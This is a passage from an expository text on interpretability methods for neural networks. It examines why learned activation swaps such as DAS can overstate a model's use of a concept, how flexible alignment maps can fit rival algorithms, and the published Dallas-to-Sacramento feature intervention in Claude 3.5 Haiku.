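Swapping only the first number changes the answer more than copying the whole state, because copying the whole state also copies the second number, which moves the answer back. Swapping along the best direction changes the answer even more. It raises the first number by 2.34, although that number is only 2 higher in the source than in the base, and it leaves out most of the change in the second number.

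To find the best direction, let θ be the angle between the gradient and the change, and consider a direction between them at an angle φ from the change. Its effect is

‖w‖ cos(θ − φ) × ‖Δ‖ cos φ = ½ ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖ (cos θ + cos(2φ − θ))

This is largest when φ is half of θ, so the best direction lies midway between the change and the gradient. Since ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖ cos θ equals w · Δ, the largest effect is

½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖) = (4 + √80)/2 ≈ 6.47

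Swapping along either the change or the gradient has an effect of 4, the same as swapping the whole state. Swapping along any direction between them has a larger effect. If the gradient and the change are at right angles, swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping along the direction midway between them does. The dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described have this form.

In practice, one direction has to work for many pairs of inputs. If all pairs share roughly the same gradient direction, swapping along the best direction has ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of swapping the whole state, where θ is now the angle between the average change and that shared direction. At 60 degrees the factor is 1.5, and at 80 degrees it is about 3.4. If the gradients point in different directions, there may be no single direction that matches the effect of the whole-state swap.

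### Objectives that reward a larger effect

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the predicted answer. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 80% on the France prompt. A whole-state swap at the readout reproduces this 80%, for a loss of 0.22. A direction that raises the probability to 99% has a loss of 0.01, so training favours it, even though the model never gave "Paris" 99% by itself.

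Tanyel and Ayvaz call such an objective effect-seeking. Tigges and colleagues trained their sentiment direction to maximise the logit difference, which rewards a larger effect without limit. A target-aimed objective is instead optimal when the swap produces a chosen effect. An example is the squared difference between the swap's effect and the total effect, which penalises effects that are too large as well as those that are too small.

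Other methods find a direction without running any swap. For instance, a researcher can subtract the average state for singular subjects from the average for plural ones, or use the weights of a linear probe. These methods are not optimized for a larger effect on the output.

Researchers face a similar choice when they look for circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. Mueller and colleagues score circuits in two ways. The first score rises with the circuit's preference for the right answer, and the second is best when this preference matches the full model's. A circuit that matched the model at every size would get about 1 on the first score. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a top value of 2.43 on this score for GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John, so here too a part of the model scored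 higher than the whole when larger effects were rewarded.

### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested their explanation at the readout, where the whole-state swap has exactly the total effect. They used fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and 90 tasks on grammar, sentiment, facts and names, which gave 1,168 usable combinations of model and task. For each combination, they trained single directions with different objectives, using the same three random starts for each objective, and measured the directions' effects on test pairs.

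When trained with cross-entropy, DAS significantly exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of the 1,168 combinations. Each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. When trained with a squared error that targeted the total effect, DAS typically came within 3% of it. A method by Bao and colleagues, which trains the swap to match the source run's probabilities for every possible next token, gave medians of 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect. The network, data and starting directions were the same, so the objective must account for the difference.

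One of the tasks uses film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", where the expected next word is "great". The source prompt replaces the two sentiment words with others such as "vile" and "hated", so the expected word becomes "terrible". In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping along the DAS direction had 3.0 times the total effect. The maximum predicted from the angle between the average change and the gradient was 3.14 times.

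Such predictions were usually accurate. In tasks with only two possible answers, the largest achievable effect could be calculated from the angle before any training, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% depending on the model. (This excludes Gemma-2, which limits the size of its logits.) The median angle was 79.7 degrees, so most of the change in the state was irrelevant to the answer, and a learned swap could have a much larger effect than copying the whole state.

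The exceptions also fit the explanation. In 28 combinations, some direction could exceed the total effect, but the one found by cross-entropy DAS did not. In 27 of these, the base's answer was "ever", which the models gave a probability of well under 1%. Most of the largest possible effect came from lowering the logit of "ever", but cross-entropy barely rewards making an improbable word even less probable.

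When the Mary-and-John sentences used twenty different names, even the best single direction produced less than the total effect in every model. The pairs contrasted different names, so their gradients pointed in different directions. With 16 directions instead of one, DAS exceeded the total effect again.

The excess persisted on new examples. On RAVEL prompts held out from training, DAS exceeded the total effect in 223 of the 224 combinations where some direction could exceed it. Held-out testing screens out effects specific to the training examples, but a direction that overshoots on every example will also overshoot on new ones. The excess often disappeared, however, when the test sentences had a different construction or template.

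### Places inside the network

DAS also had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that Tanyel and Ayvaz tested inside six small models. The median difference at those places was 14% of the total effect. In the film review, for instance, copying the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while swapping along the DAS direction produced 86%.

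Before concluding that only DAS had a positive effect at 4,300 of these places, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the whole-state swap in a second way. They swapped the state at one other part of the sentence in the same layer and measured how much swapping the first place as well added to the effect. They used this figure if it was larger on the training pairs than the effect of swapping the first place alone. Even then, at a typical one of the 4,300 places, the upper end of the confidence interval for the whole-state effect was about 0.1% of the total effect.

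One of the larger effects of a learned swap at these places came from the sentence "I heard the doctor use the word vaccination and I felt very". The DAS swap at "very" in layer 12 produced 49% of the total effect, while the estimate for the whole-state swap was near zero, and at most 4%.

Much of the excess came from changes in attention. An attention head gives each position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 100%. For a position's weight to rise from 1% to 50%, its score has to rise by about 4.6. The difference between the two inputs may not affect the score, in which case the whole-state swap leaves it unchanged. A learned direction can combine this difference with something that does affect the score, and so raise it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held attention at its base-run values, 58% of DAS's summed excess disappeared, but only 10% of the whole-state swap's summed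 effect did.

Changing the objective mattered here too, but the target had to match the effect available at the place being swapped. A squared error aimed at the total effect still overshot the whole-state swap by a median of 9% of the total effect, compared with 11% for cross-entropy. That target trains a swap at one word to produce the effect of changing the whole sentence. Aiming the same loss at the whole-state swap's effect at that place brought the learned effect close to it. This shows that the objective controls the size of the effect, but not that the resulting direction carries the concept, since the learned swap was trained to match the whole-state swap.

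A swap can have a larger effect than copying the whole state even if its direction wasn't learned. Outside the tasks about names, swaps along the average change in the state had 0.88 times the summed effect of the whole-state swap, and swaps along the average gradient had 0.93 times. Swaps along the direction midway between the two had 2.11 times the effect, as expected from the geometry.

### Two published results

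*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) ranked seven methods for finding directions, using 29 tasks about English grammar. In one task, the base "The author near the senators" calls for "is", and the source "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". A method's score is its largest effect across the parts of the sentence at each layer, averaged over layers. In Pythia-1b, DAS scored 10.74, a linear probe 3.66 and the difference between average states 3.17.

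They suspected that DAS owed much of this lead to its training on the model's outputs. As a control, they replaced the two answers with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". DAS could make the model produce these words too, and after subtracting its score on this control, it scored 3.34, below the probe's 4.24. DAS also had an effect in a model that had not yet learned anything.

Tanyel and Ayvaz divided CausalGym's published scores by its scores for the whole-state swap. DAS scored higher than the whole-state swap in 251 of 261 comparisons across tasks and model sizes, while the other methods did so in 112 of 1,740.

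They also found that CausalGym's released code mixes up the token positions of the base and source sentences, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected the error and reran those tasks on the five smallest models, the score for the difference between averages rose from 58–78% of the whole-state swap's score to 96–98%. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole-state swap, so the error had made the simpler methods look worse but wasn't the reason DAS outscored the whole-state swap.

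Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether DAS outperformed the whole-state swap by finding better places in the network. They measured the whole-state swap at the places where DAS did best, and it did no better there than at its own best places. DAS therefore outperformed the whole-state swap even at the same places, so better localisation doesn't explain its lead.

CausalGym's description of how information moves through Pythia-1b held up better. In sentences beginning with "No", the negation moves from that word to "that", then "has", then the main verb. The whole-state swap shows the same path. But in layers 6 to 8, the DAS swap at "No" still produces more than the total effect, while the whole-state swap produces at most 6% of it. Someone who relied on DAS alone might conclude that the model was still using the negation at "No" in those layers.

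The sentiment direction that scored 109.8% is weaker evidence that a learned swap can do more than copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code on seven models, with only 22 to 28 test prompts for each. In Pythia-1.4b the direction scored 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. No model's interval lay entirely above 100%, although Pythia-410m came close, scoring 198.8% with an interval that started at 91.9%.

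### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone who reports a learned effect compare it with the whole-state swap:

1. Measure the whole-state swap's effect at the same place, alone or together with one other part of the sentence, and give a confidence interval. At the readout, or for all positions of a layer, it equals the total effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is significantly above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the training selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
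3. If the reference is not significantly above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

In every case, they also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention held at its base-run values. Running the check at one place takes at most five runs with a swap for each test pair. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-0.5B as multiples of the total effect. The last row is from the sentence about the doctor, and the others are from the film review.

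| Place | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Ratio | Learned effect, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.048 | about 0 | none | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | none | 0.43 |

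At "cherished", almost the whole learned effect depends on changes in attention. At the readout none of it does, because no attention layers follow.

A ratio near one does not prove that the swap isolates a concept. At "sweet" in layer 8, for example, both the learned direction and the whole state could be carrying information about the likely next word instead of sentiment.

Comparing a learned swap with a whole-state swap also requires care on benchmarks that score accuracy. If both swaps get every answer right, accuracy can't show whether the learned swap does more than the whole-state swap. On RAVEL, a whole-state swap will often fail because it also copies the source city's other attributes, so a learned swap that scores higher may have isolated the country better.

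In the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe, one extension of DAS averaged 70% on RAVEL's country task in Llama-3.1, 12 percentage points more than DAS. They call the improvements significant but ask for more controls to ensure that a method finds a concept in the model rather than learning the concept itself. One such control would compare the methods only on pairs where the correct output is the source's answer, since copying the whole state should work there.

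### What the first-order theory leaves out

The additive result assumes that everything after the swap is linear. This is nearly true of the readout in most of the models, but Gemma-2 passes its logits through a function that levels off at 30. The largest effect exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of Gemma-2's 71 tasks. When Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the function, the largest effect stayed within the predicted maximum in every task.

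The theory is less accurate inside the network, where DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 places. It did so mostly through attention, whose weights don't respond linearly to the state. The three-step check doesn't depend on the theory, because it compares effects the researcher measured directly.

The reference also has practical limits. Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the state only at the last token of each part of a sentence, and combined at most two parts. Their swaps would not detect a concept that the network carries across three parts, or at earlier tokens. Inside the network, they studied only single directions, mostly in models with up to a billion parameters.

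### Can the whole-state swap miss a concept?

Suppose the gradient in the two-number example is (3, −3) instead of (3, −1). Swapping the first number then has an effect of 6 and swapping the second has an effect of −6, so swapping the whole state has no effect. If the first number carries the country and the second carries another feature that happens to change with it, the later layers respond to the country, but the whole-state swap doesn't show it.

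Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that only the net effect reaches the output, which is right for the prompts they tested. But on other prompts the second feature might stay the same, so the country would have its full effect. Opposing contributions do occur in language models. In Pythia-410M, for example, some heads work against the right answer on some tasks.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested one possible case at the readout. CausalGym's agreement tasks often change the noun as well as its number, for instance from "senators" to "minister", which might have hidden part of the effect of number. They made new pairs that changed only the number, and the excess remained. The models' medians ranged from 1.20 to 2.14 times the total effect, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had no effect on average. This rules out the noun as the explanation, but not another feature that always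 accompanies plural forms.

There is less evidence about places inside the network. At 1,147 of the 4,300 places where the whole-state swap had no significant positive effect, it had a significant negative one, pushing the answer away from the source's. The network therefore passes something on from those places, and what it passes on could include a concept whose effect another feature outweighs. For the same reason, the objective may not account for every excess. In the original example, the first number contributes 6, and the excess of 2 arises because the second number opposes it. Either way, a larger learned effect is not by itself stronger evidence.

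A researcher who suspects such a cancellation can repeat the whole-state swap on prompts where the concept changes but the other feature doesn't. If an effect appears, the cancellation had hidden it on the first set of prompts. If the effect stays near zero on every set of prompts, there is no sign that the model's answers depend on the concept at that place, even if swapping along a learned direction there can change those answers.

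## Alignment maps that can fit almost any algorithm

To conclude from a swap that a model uses a concept, we need a fourth premise, that the output changes as the concept hypothesis predicts and not as rival hypotheses predict. A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) supports the concept hypothesis only if its rivals would have scored lower. When researchers learn the alignment map, whether rivals score lower depends on which maps the researchers allow, because a flexible enough map can give contradictory hypotheses perfect scores on the same network.

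### The rock and the word processor

Philosophers met this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system to compute something. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, realises every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between states by fixed rules. In 1992 John Searle made the similar claim that the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar, as Shagrir recounts in *Computation Implementation Cognition*.

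The argument relies on a free choice of mapping. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B while a rock goes through four slightly different physical states. If "A" means the rock's first or third state and "B" means its second or fourth, the rock goes through A, B, A, B too. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* makes the point with a list of consecutive integers. If we match step N of any computation to the integer N, the list "implements" that computation, but the mapping only lists the steps.

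Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a system implements a computation only if it divides into parts whose causal relations mirror those in the computation, including on inputs that the system never received. Our mapping of the rock covers one sequence of states and doesn't specify what would have happened under other conditions. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a finite period every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through as it runs a program.

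Petroncini thinks the more obvious fault is that someone builds the rock's mapping afterwards, using knowledge of the computation. In a computer chip, by contrast, the rule that turns voltages into ones and zeros is fixed before any program runs.

Activation swaps seem to meet Chalmers's demand because they test what a network does when part of its state is different. But they don't automatically meet Petroncini's, because methods such as distributed alignment search (DAS) learn the alignment map from the outputs that the hypothesis predicts.

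### A map for every hypothesis

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a free choice of map makes even successful interventions uninformative. In their framework, an alignment map translates each state into a new list of numbers of the same length, and each new list translates back into exactly one state. To perform a swap, the researcher translates the base and source states, copies the numbers that supposedly carry the concept, translates the result back and lets the network continue. DAS uses a rotation as its map. The theorem allows any map, however irregular, under five assumptions:

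1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

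Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has some alignment map that gives it an IIA of 100%, even though the assumptions don't restrict how the network solves the task.

A small example shows how the proof works. A network receives two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and its state is those two numbers. It outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.5, so it computes whether both inputs are true. An alignment map can translate (0, 0) into (1, 1), (0, 1) into (2, 2), (1, 0) into (3, 3) and (1, 1) into (4, 4). Either number in a translated pair then identifies the whole input.

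Copying the first translated number from one input into another gives a pair such as (3, 2), which no input produces. We can therefore decide which state this pair translates back into. One hypothesis is that the first translated number carries the first input, and a rival is that it carries the second. They predict different outputs:

| Base input | Source input | Pair after the swap | If it carries the first input | If it carries the second input |
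|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | True | False |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 3) | False | True |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | True | False |

We can confirm the first hypothesis by translating (3, 2) back into (1, 1.01), for which the network outputs "true", or the rival by translating it back into (0, 0.01), for which the network outputs "false". If we do the same for the other mixed pairs, using a different state each time, either hypothesis gets an IIA of 100%.

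The general proof follows the same steps. There are countably many ordinary states but uncountably many real numbers, so a map can give every ordinary state its own value in each position of the new list. Swaps then produce only countably many new combinations. Uncountably many states lead to each answer, so there is always an unused state that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues repeat this construction for each layer and use the spare numbers to keep the information that later steps need.

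In the example, whoever builds the map has to work out the algorithm's answer for each swap in advance, and the network only needs to have a state that produces that answer. The proof also maps mixed pairs to off-distribution states. A distance check could miss these states because they can be extremely close to ordinary ones, as (1, 1.01) is to (1, 1).

The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, almost certainly satisfy the second when their weights are random, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two identical states. The third can fail in some language models because they may be unable to produce certain words. A bigger limitation is that the theorem only shows that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number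 of examples or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### Swaps in networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest maps selected individual numbers in the state. Linear maps rotated the state, as DAS does. Non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, which can also bend and stretch the space of states.

They first repeated the DAS experiments on small networks that judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. With linear maps, the hypothesis that the network compares each pair separately scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, as in the original experiments. With a ten-layer non-linear map, it scored almost perfectly in every layer, so the scores no longer appeared to show where the network holds these comparisons. The most complex maps also reached over 80% on networks with random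 weights, where chance is about 50%.

The second set of experiments used Pythia language models of four sizes and sentences like the one about Mary and John. The hypothesized algorithm records whether the repeated name came first or second, then outputs the other name. Only the two largest models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and did so perfectly when the models had random weights.

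The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. The table shows how maps of different complexity performed during its training.

| Map | IIA during the model's training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, even before training |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Similar, but with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
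| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

The score for linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy, as we would expect if the maps detected something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

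The strongest evidence that flexible maps can't distinguish hypotheses comes from networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to use an algorithm they had chosen. The networks compare three pairs of objects and answer "true" if the objects match in pair 2 and in at least one other pair. Two algorithms can compute this answer. The first checks whether pairs 1 and 2 both match and whether pairs 2 and 3 both match, then answers "true" if either check succeeds. The second checks whether pair 1 or pair 3 matches, then answers "true" if that check succeeds and pair 2 also matches. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first algorithm's intermediate results in its second layer and another to hold the second algorithm's, then tested both algorithms on each network.

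| Algorithm trained into the network | Its IIA, linear map | Rival's IIA, linear map | Difference with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and" steps, then "or" | About 1.00 | About 0.75 | Almost none |
| One "or" step, then "and" | About 1.00 | About 0.65 | None |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both cases, while non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores to both the right algorithm and the wrong one. But the comparison favours linear maps, because the researchers had trained the network to store each intermediate result in its own group of individual numbers. A linear map might have missed the algorithm if the network had encoded it in a more complicated way.

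Even the most flexible maps didn't fit every algorithm. On the task with two pairs of objects, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map for the hypothesis that the network carries forward the identity of the first object. A non-linear map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples it never exceeded 55%, even on its training examples. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the map was too small to represent the complicated function in their proof.

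The results also depended on the test examples. In the main experiments on names, the test sentences were new, but the names in them could also appear in training. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, they found no map that worked for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear one fairly well. The earlier success on random models therefore probably depended on the particular names, while the trained model had something that also applied to new ones.

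### What the reply concedes

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and compare it to Putnam's argument. By their definition, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of maps if some map in the class translates the network's states so that interventions on them have the effects the algorithm predicts. If the class contains every possible map, nearly every network implements every algorithm for its task.

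They are willing to accept even this permissive definition. On the interventionist theory, a causal explanation should let us control a system and predict what would happen if things were different, and a perfect map does both. It also lets a researcher change one of the algorithm's variables without disturbing the others. But they think such a map still does not provide a good explanation.

The paper's example is a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. The circuit stores whether the first pair match, but this value has no effect on the output, because the circuit computes the final answer separately from all four objects. It never stores whether the second pair match, but we can work this out from the first stored value and the final answer, because the second pair match exactly when those two values are the same. An alignment map that includes this calculation makes the circuit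 count as implementing the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results.

To change the first relation but not the second, an intervention through this map must also change the stored answer, which changes the output. A researcher can therefore control the output through such a map even though the circuit doesn't use the stored relation, because the circuit's ordinary answers never depend on it.

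Geiger and colleagues consider allowing only linear maps, requiring the parts of the network that a map picks out to be natural in some sense, and starting from an independent account of what those parts represent. They adopt none of these restrictions as a general rule, and expect the right one to vary between brains and artificial networks and from task to task. They propose that an explanation should use parts that are "native to how the system works", and that we can recognise these parts by whether the explanation generalises.

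We usually want to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, as well as explain the behaviour we have already seen, and most tasks have no complete list of examples. Suppose a child can say whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, and our explanation is that the child compares each pair and then compares the results. The child should then also succeed with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, provided that the child can tell up from down. If the child can tell up from down but still fails with arrows, the child may represent sameness only for shapes and faces.

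A study by Huang and colleagues, cited by Geiger and colleagues, offers some evidence that this works for language models. In the study, causal variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on variants of a task. For instance, a model that checks whether a price lies between two numbers might receive the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. A map that only lists the right output for each training pair would not help make this prediction.

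But generalisation has to mean more than success on held-out examples. The non-linear maps that aligned the wrong algorithm with the networks that compare three pairs also worked on held-out inputs, which were new samples of the same kind. The new names were a harder test because a map could not have memorised them, and new tasks or currencies would be harder still.

Geiger and colleagues also stress that the maps in the theorem are difficult to find, and write that even reversible neural networks couldn't learn them. That was true for the algorithm that carries forward the first object. But Sutter and colleagues did learn maps that scored almost perfectly for several other algorithms, including wrong ones, so the difficulty of finding a map is not a reliable safeguard.

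### Do networks encode concepts linearly?

If networks encode concepts along directions, researchers have a good reason to allow only linear maps. One argument that networks do this is that the components in later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the state, so they can easily use information along a direction. Researchers have also found directions that appear to control arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and many other behaviours. But Geiger and colleagues note that these studies assumed linear maps would reveal the relevant variables. The studies' success shows that linear maps often work, but it doesn't rule out variables that linear maps miss.

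Non-linear encodings do occur in small networks. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a component of their state. The component's direction identified the symbol, and its size identified the symbol's position. If a symbol occurred twice, both occurrences lay along the same line, so a swap along any direction that changed one would also change the other.

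The evidence from language models is less clear. Engels and colleagues found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they arrange numbers along a helix. These results rule out the idea that each concept has a single direction, but they are compatible with linear maps, because a circle lies in a plane and a researcher can swap both directions of the plane together. White and colleagues found that non-linear probes recover the structure of sentences better than linear ones, but a probe can't show that the model uses that structure.

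The history of Othello-GPT is a reason to be cautious about claims of non-linear encoding. Kenneth Li and colleagues first described its representation of the board as non-linear, and Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. This gives some support for linear maps, but researchers who search mainly with linear maps are unlikely to find exceptions.

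Researchers want to use swaps to discover how networks encode concepts, but they have to assume an answer when they choose the maps. Sutter and colleagues call this circularity the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss a concept that the network uses, while more flexible ones may find a concept that it doesn't use, and there is no agreed way to balance these risks. Researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off, since a complex probe can itself learn the task from the state.

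Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't remove the second risk either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a number to a language model's state that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. No later component reads this number. A second number, stored along another direction, controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Say the first number is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the second is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A swap along the diagonal between the two directions, from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter", adds 2 to both numbers. This changes the verb from "is" to "are", so the model seems to use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

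This resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, but here the second direction is active on ordinary inputs and belongs to a different concept. The unaltered model also writes "is" after "The woman", which refutes this particular hypothesis. But ordinary behaviour could not refute a false account of how the model reaches answers that it does give. The researchers also found such features in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

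### Many explanations of one small network

More than one explanation can pass even without a learned map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations and test each one. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or check for each of the two cases in which only one is true.

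They first looked for circuits that still give the right answers when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that was consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500.

They also started from algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested only two algorithms on this network but found 159 different mappings with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

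The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

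Only the mappings bear directly on swaps, because Méloux and colleagues tested circuits by deletion and interpretations by consistency. The 159 mappings are also not 159 rival theories of how the network computes XOR, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. Both mappings could be right, since a network may hold the same intermediate result in more than one place. The two algorithms that both scored 100% are a more serious problem, because a researcher who had tested only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

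XOR is also an unusually weak test. Ignoring random noise, it has four possible inputs and so only 16 pairs of base and source. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell as they added operations, up to four, though several explanations usually remained. This suggests that a richer task can rule out more hypotheses.

Two other papers make the same point about causal abstraction in general. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment maps between a given network and a given high-level model are not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not establish where the low-level model represents each high-level variable.

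Méloux and colleagues ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different things but make the same predictions. If a researcher only wants to predict or control a network, several explanations may be equally good. But someone who claims that a model uses one concept rather than another needs a test for which the two hypotheses predict different results. Choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, because in these experiments that criterion didn't leave a single explanation.

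### Fixing the maps beforehand

It would be a mistake to conclude from these results that swaps show nothing. The theorem is about maps that researchers may choose freely to fit a hypothesis. A whole-state swap has no such map, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt that the copied state changed the output, although this alone doesn't identify the concept. With a learned swap, we can ask how likely the score would have been if a rival hypothesis were true:

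strength of the evidence = P(score | concept hypothesis) / P(score | rival hypothesis)

If the allowed maps can fit both hypotheses perfectly, a perfect score is equally likely under each, so the ratio is 1 and the score isn't evidence for either. Non-linear maps came close to this on the networks that compare three pairs. With linear maps, the built-in algorithm scored about 1.00 and its rival 0.65 to 0.75, so a perfect score with a linear map was good evidence about those networks.

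A learned swap can therefore support only a claim about a particular class of maps, such as "some rotation of this layer makes the network behave as the country hypothesis predicts, and no rotation we found does so for the next-word hypothesis". Researchers have to choose the class before seeing the scores. Otherwise, if a linear map failed, they could try a two-layer map, then a four-layer one, and report the first that succeeded. They also have to test the rival hypothesis with the same class of maps and as much training, or its lower score may only reflect a less thorough search.

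Testing on random networks and new inputs helps show whether a class of alignment maps is too flexible. If the maps score as well on a network with random weights as on the trained one, the score is not evidence of anything the trained network learned. But on the sentences about names, this check gave opposite results depending on whether the test names also appeared in training. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance both which maps to allow and how the test inputs will differ from the training inputs.

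## Testing a published concept swap

Researchers at Anthropic made their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku name "Sacramento" as the capital of the state containing Dallas by suppressing the model's internal features for Texas and activating features for California. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) presents the result as evidence that the model first works out the state and then finds its capital. Some of the same researchers published a similar experiment in 2026, with newer models and many more swaps.

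### From Texas to California

Claude completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or by recalling a similar sentence from its training data.

To find out which, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, with only a few active at once. They labelled features by reading texts that activate them, and grouped features with related labels by hand. On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the logit of "Austin". There was also a direct positive connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

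The transcoder only approximates Claude, so the researchers tested this account by intervening on Claude itself. They first inhibited one group of features at a time by clamping the features to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

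The researchers repeated the analysis with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of features for California. When they ran the Dallas prompt again with the Texas group inhibited and the California group activated, the model answered "Sacramento". They also tried features for other places. If the place wasn't a US state, they had to inject its features more strongly to change the answer, perhaps because such features fit less naturally into the mechanism. Because the researchers chose the strength instead of copying values from the Oakland run, the intervention is closer to steering than to an ordinary activation swap.

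Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they describe as existence proofs. They warn that some of their checks on internal features are trivial, because the intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the transcoder's account. They therefore give most weight to the model's final output.

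### From France to China

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a different method to find a concept. Their Jacobian lens assigns a direction in each layer to every token in the model's vocabulary. The direction for "China" shows which small changes to a state would make the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to say "China" at that position or later.

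A lens swap exchanges the amounts of two such directions in a state. If v_F and v_C are the directions for France and China, and c_F and c_C are their amounts, the new state is

h + α(c_F − c_C)(v_C − v_F)

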